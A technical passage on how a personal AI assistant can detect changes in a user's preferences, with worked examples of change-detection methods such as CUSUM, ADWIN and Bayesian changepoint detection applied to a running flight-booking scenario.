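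Silence about a topic is a slower signal that the model is outdated. Suppose a runner asks about her marathon training once a week on average, at random times. If she is still training, the chance that she asks nothing for three weeks is 5%. If she asks only once a month on average, it takes three months of silence for that chance to fall to 5%. She may also be silent because she is on holiday or using another app.

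The age of an entry is the weakest evidence, but it is always available. If 2% of preferences of a certain kind change each month, an entry that nobody has confirmed for a year has a 78% chance of still being right. Age can therefore help an assistant choose which entries to check, but it isn't a reason to drop one.

| Signal | How soon it comes | How it misleads | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
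| Stated correction | At once, if the person notices a problem and speaks up | Usually concerns one reply | Most often a constraint, but people can state a new goal or value too |
| Rejected output | At the first proposal that the change affects | Has many possible reasons | That something may be wrong, but not what |
| Edited output | At the first draft that the change affects | Often fits only the case at hand | A constraint, along with the version the person wanted |
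| Repeated request | Within minutes in one chat, or over weeks across several | Within one chat, usually means a poor reply | A missing or outdated constraint |
| Work redone by hand | After the task, often out of the assistant's sight | A quick fix may be easier than explaining | A new goal or constraint |
| Topic that stops coming up | After about three times the usual gap | Holidays, busy periods, other apps | A dropped goal, occasionally a changed value |
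| Event mentioned | Often before behaviour changes | Most events leave most preferences alone | Which goals, constraints or values to doubt |
| Time since last confirmation | Builds up steadily | Most old entries may still be right | Nothing about what has changed |

A later section covers how to interpret events, which takes more than spotting the word "baby". Changed values are hard to detect from any one signal, because a value affects many goals at once. Someone who turns down a beef recipe may just dislike beef, but if she also starts turning down leather shoes, it's more likely that her views about animals have changed.

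### What close watching costs in privacy

Baumann and colleagues could count deleted lines only because the developers had installed a tool that logs their prompts, the agent's replies and actions, and who wrote each line of code. The developers had chosen to use it, and their projects were already public. An assistant would need similar access to its principal's email or bank account to find out whether she had booked her own flight.

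Such a log also describes the person. Baumann and colleagues classified users as "vague requesters" or "mind changers" from the same records that show where a coding agent fails, and an employer might like to see those labels. Changes in a person's values are the most sensitive. If an assistant notices that a man no longer asks about church services, it has made a guess about his faith, which he may not have discussed with his family. A shared inbox also exposes other people, such as the traveller's husband, who never agreed to the logging.

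An assistant can reduce this burden by keeping less. To detect the new mother's change, it only needs to record whether each flight it proposed was the cheapest, whether it was direct and whether she took it. It can then discard the messages around the booking. But it can't later test an explanation that nobody thought of at the time, such as the hour of departure.

### Selective feedback

More access doesn't solve every problem, because people react only to what they see. The new mother sees only the cheapest fare. When that fare is direct, she accepts it as readily as she did before the birth, so her acceptance doesn't show whether she has changed. Rejecting a fare with a connection is more informative, because she is five times as likely to do so if she has changed than if she hasn't.

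But the rejections don't show what she wants. Suppose the assistant thinks she either wants direct flights or is short of money. On a route where the cheapest fare always involves a connection, either could lead her to reject three proposals in four, so more rejections wouldn't help the assistant tell which is true. Now suppose the assistant adds a direct flight for £60 more, which she would book 80% of the time if she wants direct flights and 4% of the time if she is short of money. A single booking would then favour the first explanation by 20 to 1.

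People reason in a similar way about what others could have done. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed participants a dot moving through a maze with three possible goals and asked which one it was heading for. Participants rated goals A and B about equally likely while the path suited both equally well. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B. If the dot went round the wall anyway, participants thought B less likely, so the same path was more informative when the dot could have taken a shorter one.

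Showing the woman the direct flight beside the cheapest one takes a few seconds of her attention. If the assistant books flights without asking her first, it has to pay the higher fare to test whether her preference has changed. Choosing the direct flight for every tenth booking would cost an average of £6 per booking, and at two bookings a week, up to five weeks could pass after a change before the first test. Testing on every fourth booking would cut the wait to two weeks at most but raise the average cost to £15. Waiting for a reason for doubt, such as a rejected connection, and offering the alternative then is cheaper. Some tests are wrong at any price, such as ordering meat for a vegetarian to find out whether she still minds, when the assistant could ask her.

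### Estimating how well the model fits

Robots that work near people face a related problem, and they have a way of measuring how well their model explains a person's behaviour overall. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied it to a small drone flying around someone who is walking. The drone assumes that the person has a certain goal, such as reaching the door, and that she is more likely to choose actions that serve this goal well:

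P(*c*) = exp(β · *V*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *V*(*c*′))

Here *V*(*c*) is the value of choice *c* under the assumed goal, and the sum runs over all available choices. If β is zero, every choice is equally likely, and if it is large, the person nearly always makes the best choice for that goal. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how far the robot should trust its model. A person who keeps making choices that look irrational may have good reasons that are missing from the robot's model.

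The robot starts with a probability for each of about ten possible values of β. After each action, it multiplies each probability by how likely that value of β made the action, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

The travel assistant could do the same. Suppose it assumes that the new mother puts price first, and it repeatedly offers her a choice between a cheap connecting flight and a more expensive direct one. Under the assumed goal, the cheap flight is worth one point more. If β can be 0, 1 or 3, the chance that she picks the direct flight is 50%, 27% or 5% respectively. Her past behaviour has fitted the assumption well, so the assistant starts with most of the probability on β = 3. She then picks the direct flight three times in a row.

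| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 15% | 80% | 2.55 |
| After one dearer flight | 24% | 39% | 37% | 1.49 |
| After two | 50% | 43% | 7% | 0.65 |
| After three | 68% | 32% | 1% | 0.34 |

For the first line of the update, the assistant multiplies 5% by 0.50, 15% by 0.27 and 80% by 0.05, which gives about 0.025, 0.040 and 0.038. It then divides each product by their total to get 24%, 39% and 37%. If she had picked the cheap flight instead, the average would have risen only from 2.55 to 2.67, because the assistant already expected that choice.

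Fisac and colleagues tested the method using recordings of 16 people walking and simulated drone flights. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. A drone that kept re-estimating β stayed further from them and reached its destination sooner than drones with β fixed at a high or low value. When people headed for a destination missing from the drone's model, the re-estimating drone kept a similar distance to the others and was several seconds faster. Estimating β did no harm when the model was complete.

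An assistant can't expect the same speed, because the motion-capture system recorded each walker's position about 235 times a second, while the travel assistant sees two decisions a week. The absolute size of β is hard to interpret. Doubling every value in *V* and halving β gives the same predictions, so estimates are comparable only if the scale of *V* stays fixed. People with unsteady tastes will also have a low β from the start. A fall from a person's own usual level is therefore better evidence of a change than a low β. The next section covers how large a fall should raise an alarm.

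There is also a choice about what to do when β is low. Fisac's drone trusts its predictions less and leaves more room. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β the other way round, to decide how much a robot arm should learn when a person pushes it:

new weights = old weights − α · P(explained) · (change in features)

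The weights are the robot's estimate of what the person cares about, and α sets the size of each step. P(explained) is the probability that something in the robot's model accounts for the push. If it is near zero, the robot ignores the push and keeps its old weights. In a study with 12 participants, this reduced unwanted learning when people corrected something that the robot couldn't represent. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but how well they felt the robot understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. The rule would be dangerous in a travel assistant, which would ignore the new mother's unexpected choices and go on proposing connections. When an assistant has low confidence in its model, it should rely less on the old entry.

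### Three causes of a poor fit

A fall in β means the assumed goal explains the person's behaviour less well than before. The obvious explanation is that she has changed, but an assistant can infer this only if its model allows for change. Baker and colleagues compared several models of how people judge a dot's goal. One assumed that the goal never changes, so it could treat a detour only as noise, and it matched people's judgements best at a low β of 0.5. Another allowed the goal to switch after any move with probability γ, and did best with β at 2.0 and γ at 0.25. The switching model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.97, against 0.82 for the fixed one. When participants had seen the whole path and judged the dot's goal at an earlier point, the correlations were 0.95 for the switching model and 0.57 for the fixed one.

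These results show how people interpret behaviour but not how often they are right, because the dots had no goals beyond those the experimenters gave them. A much simpler rule that used only the latest move also came close, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. It failed mainly when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. An assistant that relied only on its principal's latest choice would have a worse problem, because it would react to any random variation in the principal's responses.

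The parameter γ is a hazard rate, measured per move instead of per month. For example, suppose the travel assistant allows a 2% chance that the woman began to prioritize direct flights just before the three choices in the table, and uses the same starting probabilities for β under either goal. After she chooses three direct flights that cost more, the probability that she switched is 63%. If the assistant had not allowed for a switch, it would have concluded that she had become erratic.

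A model can also fail to fit because an entry was wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches without consulting the user. The user neither accepts nor refuses, and moves on. Chen and colleagues gave two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, simulated histories with ignored proposals like this one. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. In real ChatGPT conversations, users don't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals, so agents have many opportunities to make this mistake.

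An entry like this can look outdated. It may sit in memory for months until a sales pitch arrives and the assistant declines it. When the user complains, the assistant may conclude that his preference has changed, although he never had it. If an entry fits poorly the first time it matters, it may never have been right, but the best check is where it came from. Models often misread the original conversation, so having it isn't enough. Chen and colleagues tested four models on pairs of histories, one in which the user accepted a proposal and one in which he ignored it. Even with the full conversation available, the models acted correctly on both histories in only 3% to 14% of pairs. When the researchers added a record of who had proposed each arrangement and whether the user had accepted it, along with a check before important actions, unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% with one model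 and from 30% to 9% with another.

The remaining cause is that the model lacks the feature that matters. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot could consider only the efficiency of the movement and the distances to a table and a laptop. No combination of these explained what people did, so β was low for every goal the robot could represent. When a person instead switches to a goal the robot can represent, β falls for the old goal but is high for the new one. A travel assistant that records only prices and departure times would have the same problem as the robot after the birth.

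The test can fail if the missing feature is correlated with one the model has. When people started from a different position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. From one such movement, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Combining all 12 people's movements lowered its confidence, because some of the other movements passed close to the laptop. Similarly, if most direct flights on the new mother's usual route leave in the morning, the travel assistant could wrongly infer that she likes early starts. It would take a few trips on which the direct flight leaves in the evening to reveal the mistake.

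## Running a change detector on one person's behaviour

The new mother will reject some flights whether or not her preference has changed, so the travel assistant needs a rule, called a change detector, for deciding when she has rejected too many. The detector takes observations one at a time, keeps a score of the evidence for a change, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its *detection delay* is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, and a *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing has changed. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

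Engineers built most change detectors for production lines and data streams that supply thousands of observations, but the travel assistant gets only two a week. The calculations below use the figures from the travel example, in which the woman rejects 10% of proposals before the birth and 40% afterwards.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

E. S. Page published CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", in 1954 as a tool for industrial quality control. For each observation it compares how likely the observation is after the change with how likely it is before, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a score that can't fall below zero:

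*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln(*f*₁(*x*ₙ) / *f*₀(*x*ₙ)))

Here *f*₀(*x*) is the probability of observation *x* before the change and *f*₁(*x*) its probability afterwards. A rejection is four times as likely after the birth, so it adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the score. An acceptance is two-thirds as likely, so it subtracts 0.41. While nothing has changed, the score loses 0.23 per proposal on average and keeps returning to zero. After the birth it gains 0.31 per proposal on average. Without the floor at zero, two years of acceptances would build up a large negative total, which the new rejections would have to cancel before the score could rise above zero.

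Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a rule for choosing the threshold *b*. If nothing ever changes, the average number of observations before a false alarm, known as the average run length, is at least e*ᵇ*. To guarantee an average run length of at least 200 observations, or nearly two years of proposals, the assistant needs *b* = ln 200 ≈ 5.3. Four rejections in a row are enough to reach this threshold, as are five among nine proposals or six among thirteen. At 0.31 per proposal, the score reaches it after about 17 proposals, or eight and a half weeks.

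The rule is very cautious. For these two rejection rates, an exact calculation shows that a threshold of 5.3 gives an average run length of around 1,750 observations before a false alarm, which is nearly 17 years. A threshold of about 3.2 gives an average of 200, and detection then takes nine or ten observations, or about five weeks. Halme and Koivunen note that finding such a threshold usually takes simulation. Finding it also requires knowing the old rejection rate. If she used to reject 15% of proposals, rather than the rate assumed, the lower threshold would produce false alarms much more often than planned.

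CUSUM also needs the new rejection rate in advance. The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative, replaces the two probabilities with the running average of the data so far, x̄:

*m*ₙ = *m*ₙ₋₁ + (*x*ₙ − x̄ₙ − δ)

The test raises an alarm when *m* has risen more than λ above its lowest value so far. The designer chooses λ and δ, the size of increase to ignore. With rejections counted as 1 and acceptances as 0, an average of 0.1 and a δ of 0.126, a rejection adds 0.77 to *m* and an acceptance subtracts 0.23. These are the CUSUM steps divided by 1.79, so the two tests behave almost identically. Choosing δ still requires an assumption about the new rejection rate, since a δ that suits a jump to 40% is too large for a jump to 20%. The running average also rises gradually after the change, which slows detection slightly.

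### The Drift Detection Method

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a detector that doesn't need to know the new rate. It monitors the errors of a learned model, which for the travel assistant are the rejections. After *i* observations, let *p*ᵢ be the share of errors so far, with standard deviation

*s*ᵢ = √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *i*)

The method stores *p*min and *s*min, the values of *p*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ reaches *p*min + 2*s*min and declares a change when it reaches *p*min + 3*s*min. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as false. If it declares a change, it discards everything from before the warning and learns a new model from the data that came after it.

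Suppose the woman rejected ten of her first 100 proposals. Then *p*min is 0.10 and *s*min is 0.03, so the warning level is 0.16 and the alarm level is 0.19. At her new rejection rate of 40%, the warning comes after about 11 more proposals. The alarm comes after about 24, or 12 weeks, when the sum of *p*ᵢ (0.158) and *s*ᵢ (0.033) passes 0.19.

Because *p*ᵢ is an average over the whole history, the method is slower to detect a change in people the assistant has served longer. After 400 proposals at 10%, the alarm takes about 43 more proposals to go off.

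A short history causes the opposite problem, false alarms. The method relies on an approximation that needs more than 30 observations. Suppose the woman rejects exactly one of her first 31 proposals, which has a 13% chance of happening. The alarm level is then 0.127. If she rejects four of the next 19, she has rejected 10% of 50 proposals, exactly as expected. But *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ is now 0.142, which is above the alarm level, so the method has already declared a change.

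Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples between changes. On one of them, it cut a decision tree's final error rate from 26.5% to 1.6%. It raised no false alarms on census data with no expected drift. But 1,000 proposals would take the travel assistant more than nine years. Even when the alarm comes on time, the method would have to learn from only about 13 proposals made since the warning, around five of them rejected.

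### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare designers from guessing how quickly things change. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent observations and adjusts its length to the data. After each observation, it tries every way of cutting the window into an older part with *n*₀ observations and a newer part with *n*₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a bound ε, it drops the older part. In the basic version of the method,

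ε = √( (1 / 2*m*) · ln(4*n* / δ) ), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁ and *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁

If the average has not changed, the probability of a false cut at any one step is at most δ.

With 100 proposals before the birth and δ = 0.05, the difference of 0.30 between the two rejection rates first exceeds the bound about 120 proposals after the birth, when *m* is 54.5 and ε is 0.299. This takes 60 weeks. If the assistant had seen only 50 proposals before the birth, the bound would stay above 0.30 however long it waited, because *m* can't exceed the size of the smaller part.

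ADWIN is slow because its guarantee holds for any values between 0 and 1, at every possible cut, and requires no knowledge of either rate. Waiting for an extra hundred observations hardly matters in a stream with thousands an hour.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible time of the last change. They call the number of observations since then the run length, *r*. The method needs a hazard rate per observation, *H*, and a way to predict the next observation from the current run. When a new observation *x* arrives, the method does the following:

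1. For each possible *r*, it works out π(*r*), the probability of *x* given only the last *r* observations.
2. It calculates the probability that the run continues: new P(*r* + 1) = P(*r*) · π(*r*) · (1 − *H*).
3. It calculates the probability that the run has just ended: new P(0) = Σ P(*r*) · π(*r*) · *H*.
4. It divides all of these by their total so that they add up to one.

For acceptances and rejections, the prediction can be simple. If every rejection rate is equally plausible at the start of a run, then after *k* rejections in *r* proposals, the chance that the next proposal is rejected is (*k* + 1) / (*r* + 2).

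Suppose the assistant is confident that the last 100 proposals, ten of them rejected, belong to one run. It uses a hazard rate of 2% a month, or about 0.23% per proposal. The woman now rejects three in a row. The probability of this is 11/102 · 12/103 · 13/104, or 0.16%, if the old run continues, and 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4, or 25%, if a new run began with the first of the three. The assistant weights these by the hazard rate, adds the chance that a new run began with the second or third rejection, and gets a 30% probability of a recent change. A fourth rejection raises it to 72%.

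The alarm should depend on the total probability of all short run lengths, such as those below ten. P(0) alone doesn't work as an alarm when the hazard rate is constant. Steps 2 and 3 then multiply the same terms by 1 − *H* and *H*, so P(0) always equals *H*, whatever the data.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from an oil well, share prices and the dates of mining disasters. They set *H* to 1/250 in two of these cases and 1/1,000 in the third. Fearnhead and Liu derived the same calculation independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), which applies the calculation to choosing between options whose rewards can change without notice.

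If the new rejection rate is known, a simpler Bayesian test by Shiryaev tracks only the probability that the change has already happened. If the test raises an alarm when this probability reaches 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false, provided the hazard rate is right. Halme and Koivunen compared this test with CUSUM in simulations, with both set to the same average run length. CUSUM had the shorter delay when the change came right at the start, but the Bayesian test was faster for many later changes. A principal will usually change long after the assistant starts watching, which favours the Bayesian test.

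### Delay against false alarms

| Detector | What it needs in advance | Proposals from change to alarm | Time | Extra rejections meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, exact threshold for an average of 200 | Old and new rates | 9–10 | 5 weeks | 3 |
| CUSUM, guaranteed average of at least 200 | Old and new rates | 17 | 8–9 weeks | 5 |
| Drift Detection Method | 100 earlier proposals | 24 | 12 weeks | 7 |
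| ADWIN, δ = 0.05 | 100 earlier proposals | 120 | 60 weeks | 36 |

The detectors in the table don't have equal false alarm rates, so the comparison is rough. But when data are scarce, detectors that make few assumptions clearly perform much worse than those that make more. An assistant that watches one person should use whatever it knows about likely changes.

Halme and Koivunen cite a theorem by Lai that limits how quickly any detector can respond. When false alarms are rare, the delay is at least about ln(γ) / *I*, where γ is the average run length and *I* is the average amount that one observation adds to the CUSUM score after the change. *I* is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in the travel example it is 0.31.

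The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so doubling the average run length before a false alarm adds only 2.2 observations, or about a week. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the woman's rejection rate had risen to only 20%, *I* would be 0.044 and the CUSUM delay would be 119 observations instead of 17. The delay also depends on how noisy the person's behaviour was before the change. The same rise of 30 percentage points takes about seven observations to detect in someone who used to reject 1% of proposals, and about 24 in someone who used to reject 20%.

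Language models' memory systems show the same trade-off. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested several of these systems on simulated users whose preferences sometimes changed. A system that retrieved the most recent statements adapted fastest, with a lag of 2.8, but wrongly updated its memory in 41.2% of cases where the user had only been sarcastic, made a typo or given weak evidence. A system with a fixed summary made this mistake in 25.4% of these cases, but its lag was 7.2. A system that kept the full history was between the two on both measures.

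Some memory systems contain an explicit detector. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, score each conversation on five preferences, including tone, length and formality. For each preference they keep two averages: one over a short window of recent turns (SW), and one over the whole history that gives old turns gradually less weight (EMA). The detection score is

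*C* = |SW − EMA| / (ε + √(Var(SW) + Var(EMA)))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When *C* passes a threshold, the system can rewrite its prompt or reorganise its memory. But the system measures length, formality and density of information from the assistant's own replies, so an alarm on these may only mean that the assistant has started writing differently. Sun and colleagues evaluated the method by the quality of answers to questions about long conversations, which doesn't reveal its delay or its false alarm rate.

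### Watching fifty preferences at once

An assistant has to watch many preferences besides those about flights. Suppose it runs 50 detectors, each averaging 200 observations between false alarms, and observes each preference twice a week. Together, the detectors will raise a false alarm every two weeks on average, or 26 a year. If 2% of the preferences really change each month, there are about 12 real changes a year, so about two in three alarms are false.

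Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that if nothing ever changes and someone waits for the first alarm, 100% of the alarms will be false. This is true however high the threshold is, even if the first alarm takes ten years. They therefore divide the expected proportion of false alarms by the expected monitoring time, and call this ratio "error over patience". If the ratio is at most α, the expected proportion of false alarms is at most α times the expected monitoring time, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop and look.

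Their method uses *e-detectors*, which are scores that can't be negative and whose expected value, while nothing has changed, grows by no more than one per observation. CUSUM becomes an e-detector if it multiplies the probability ratios instead of adding their logarithms. The simplest procedure divides the permitted error equally among the preferences. With *K* preferences and a permitted rate of β false alarms per observation, it declares a change in any preference whose score reaches *K*/β. For 50 preferences and one false alarm per 200 observations, the threshold is 50 × 200 = 10,000. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so the flight detector takes about 30 observations instead of 17. Controlling false alarms across all 50 preferences therefore delays detection by another six or seven weeks.

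A second procedure lowers the threshold when several preferences appear to change together. If *r* of them have scores of at least *K*/(α*r*), it declares a change in all *r*. With the same figures, five preferences that change together need scores of only 2,000 each, which takes about 24 observations. This suits an assistant because a birth or a new job tends to change several preferences at once. In simulations with 100 streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that the procedure reported more of the real changes, and reported them sooner, than a version of CUSUM with comparable protection against false alarms. Bayesian methods did well when the changes followed the distribution those methods assumed.

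These guarantees require only that, while nothing has changed, the multiplier for each observation averages one or less given everything seen so far. In the travel example, the multipliers are 4 for a rejection and 2/3 for an acceptance, so with a 10% chance of rejection the average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The guarantee holds even if her decisions depend on one another, as long as her chance of rejecting a proposal never rises above 10% before the change. It fails if she has a bad week and turns down almost everything, as people sometimes do.

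A detector with a long average run length could also raise many false alarms in the first few days, because a few extremely long waits would bring the average back up, as *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out. Detectors built by setting a threshold on an e-detector can't do this. Even when the risk is spread evenly over time, an average run length of 200 leaves a 12% chance of a false alarm in the first three months.

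### Getting more from the same person

An assistant that tracks fifty preferences can also pool the evidence from related ones. Suppose the birth changes what the woman wants from flights, hotels and restaurants, with the same jump from 10% to 40% in each, and the assistant makes two proposals a week in each category. A single CUSUM for all three gains 0.93 per round of proposals and reaches 5.3 in six rounds, or three weeks.

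But if only her flight preference has changed, the hotels and restaurants each take away 0.23 per round. The total then loses 0.14 per round on average, and the shared detector may never raise an alarm. Halme and Koivunen describe ways round this. One keeps a separate CUSUM for each stream and adds up the scores, so the unchanged ones can't fall below zero and drag down the rest. Another, by Xie and Siegmund, assumes that each stream has a probability *p* of being affected and adds up

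ln(1 − *p* + *p* · e*ᴳ*)

where *G* is the evidence for a change in that stream. With *p* = 0.1, a *G* of 1 contributes only 0.16, while a *G* of 5 contributes 2.76, so slight noise in dozens of unchanged preferences hardly counts.

Halme and Koivunen compared six such methods on 100 simulated streams. When only one stream changed, the methods that discount weak evidence detected the change fastest. When all 100 changed slightly, the fastest method was one that pulls the estimated changes towards a common value. A life event probably changes several streams but not all of them. Pooling also means the assistant may learn that something about travel has changed without learning what.

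Adams and MacKay's method needs a prior for what each new run will look like, and other people's data can supply it. Without that data, the assistant would treat all rejection rates as equally plausible. If other new parents typically reject about 40% of cheapest-fare proposals, it can start from that figure instead. Suppose the principal rejects eight of the next 20 proposals. The evidence for a change is then 3.8 times as strong as it would be if the assistant had started with no expectation, which saves about four observations. This prior would delay detection if her behaviour changed in an unusual way, so the assistant should leave some probability for other rates.

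*The hazard rate* can rise after a life event. Raising it from the usual 0.23% per proposal to the 7.6% from the HorizonBench dataset, noise included, shortens the detection delay by 11 or 12 observations, or nearly six weeks. No other remedy here saves as much time without requiring more from her.

Richer observations raise *I*, the average gain per proposal. The assistant already knows whether each proposed flight was direct, and if the detector uses this information, *I* rises from 0.31 to 0.45 and the delay falls from 17 observations to 12.

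The assistant can detect a change even sooner by choosing which options to show. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that pick the observation with the largest expected *I*, but occasionally pick at random in case the current estimate is wrong. If she would book the direct flight for £60 more 80% of the time now, but would have booked it only 4% of the time before the birth, each time she faces that choice adds 2.1 on average, and about three times are enough to detect the change.

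### Reactions that come late or not at all

All these detectors assume that the principal reacts to each proposal before the assistant makes the next one. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) criticises existing methods for drifting data because they make this assumption, which rarely holds in working systems. For example, the assistant may not learn what the woman thought of a hotel until after her stay.

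*What Changed?* (2026) measured how much late labels slow detection. Its detector found a change in which responses were right after 1,300 samples when the labels came immediately, after 2,300 when they came 1,000 samples late, and after 3,300 when they came 2,000 late, so detection took longer by the length of the delay. Late labels didn't affect the detection of changes in the situations themselves, which doesn't use labels. If feedback on hotels arrives six weeks after booking, a detector that would otherwise take eight and a half weeks takes more than 14.

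Late labels also create what *DT-GOL* (2026) calls a "blind adaptation zone" after each change, when new situations follow the new pattern but the labels arriving still reflect the old one. A hotel assistant that learned continuously would spend those six weeks training on what the woman wanted before the birth.

Some detectors need no labels. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express adapted classical quality-control charts to work this way. In their experiments, the method detected more changes than earlier methods using the same amount of computation. An assistant could use such a detector to notice that someone has begun asking about prams, but not that she now wants a different answer to the same flight request.

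When labels are scarce but available on request, the assistant can choose which to ask for. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents a method for detecting changes that affect only some situations, as the birth affects only connecting flights. The method uses part of a fixed labelling budget to check cases near past errors, choosing each past case with a probability proportional to its squared error. It uses the rest to check kinds of situation it hasn't checked recently, favouring those with the longest gaps. It then tracks the largest errors and their spread, and raises an alarm if either passes a limit.

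In simulations and on British electricity prices, the method found local changes with fewer labels than its competitors. An assistant would get each label by asking a question or making an unusual proposal. If it were limited to one a week, it might mostly ask about connecting flights after its principal rejects a few, and occasionally check a preference it hasn't asked about for a year, such as an aisle seat.

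## Letting old evidence fade: windows and decay

A change detector leaves the assistant's estimate alone until the alarm goes off. An assistant can also continuously give old evidence less weight, so that its estimate follows the principal without any alarm. The simplest method is a *fixed window*, which uses only the last *W* observations. With a window of 39 proposals, the travel assistant's estimate of the rejection rate is about 10% at the birth. It reaches 25% after 19 or 20 more proposals and 40% after 39, when the last proposal from before the birth drops out of the window.

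A fixed window gives each proposal full weight until the moment it drops out. Exponential decay reduces the weight gradually. At each new observation, the assistant multiplies the weight of all its earlier evidence by a *decay factor* *d*, a number below one:

new estimate = *d* · old estimate + (1 − *d*) · *x*

Here *x* is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance. With *d* = 0.95, the expected estimate *k* proposals after the birth is 0.40 − 0.30 · 0.95*ᵏ*. It reaches 25%, halfway from 10% to 40%, when 0.95*ᵏ* = 0.5, which gives *k* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5. At two proposals a week, this *half-life* is just under seven weeks.

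The price is an estimate that keeps moving even if the woman doesn't change. Around a steady rejection rate *p*, its standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) · (1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*) ) = √(0.09 · 0.05 / 1.95) ≈ 0.048

or nearly 5 percentage points. The window of 39 proposals has the same standard error. Decay gets halfway six proposals sooner than the window, but after 39 proposals its estimate is still only 36%.

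| Decay factor | Half-life in proposals | Half-life in weeks | Standard error when nothing has changed | Weight of year-old evidence, compared with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 10 points | Under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.9 points | Under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 points | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 17 | 3.0 points | 12% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 34 | 2.1 points | 35% |

The best factor depends on how often the preference changes. Suppose changes of size Δ occur with hazard rate *H* per observation, and a single observation has standard deviation σ. The average squared error is then roughly σ²(1 − *d*)/2 from noise plus *H*Δ²/(2(1 − *d*)) from lagging behind. The sum is smallest when

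1 − *d* = (Δ / σ) · √*H*

In the travel example, Δ and σ are both 0.30, so only the hazard rate matters. That rate is 2% a month, or 0.23% per proposal. The square root of the per-proposal rate is 0.048, and subtracting this from 1 gives 0.952, so a decay factor of 0.95 is about right.

A drawback of fading, whatever the value of *d*, is that the assistant never concludes that something has changed, so it has no obvious occasion to ask her what.

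### Windows that resize

Just after a change, a short window is best, because most of the old evidence is wrong. Once the new preference has settled, a longer window gives a steadier estimate. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, let the window's length vary for this reason, as ADWIN later did with a statistical test. Their program FLORA2 learns rules for sorting objects into two classes, such as "small and red" against everything else. After each example, it checks how accurate its recent predictions were and how many examples its rules cover for their length. It then adjusts the window:

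- If accuracy is below 70% and falling, or the rules have become long for what they cover, it drops the oldest 20% of the window.
- If the rules are accurate and compact, it keeps the length the same. If they are extremely compact, it shortens the window by one.
- Otherwise it lengthens the window by one, to gather more evidence.

In one test of FLORA2, the correct rule changed after every 40 examples. Accuracy fell sharply each time and soon approached 100% again. When a new rule gradually replaced the old one over as many as 200 examples, FLORA2 usually regained high accuracy shortly after the transition ended.

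If FLORA2 flagged possible drift after five travel proposals in a row, it would cut a window of 100 to about 35. But it would often be wrong, because people's choices are noisier than those test examples. Widmer and Kubat found that a later version, FLORA3, performed poorly on noisy data because a single contrary example was enough to disqualify a rule. They responded with FLORA4, which keeps a rule as long as its predictions are reliably better than the overall frequency of the class it predicts. An assistant needs the same tolerance, or it would drop the rule that she likes direct flights after she rejected just one.

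### What uniform fading destroys

Suppose a woman mentions once, while ordering dinner, that she is allergic to nuts. She has no reason to repeat it as long as the assistant gets her meals right. If the assistant multiplies the weight of every entry in its model of her by 0.95 at each interaction, and deletes entries that fall below 5% of their starting weight, it will delete the allergy after 59 interactions. At two interactions a week, that takes about seven months.

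Counting only relevant interactions helps, since a flight proposal gives no evidence about whether she eats nuts, but it doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that avoids nuts never sees her refuse them, so even a year of dinners adds no evidence beyond the single remark.

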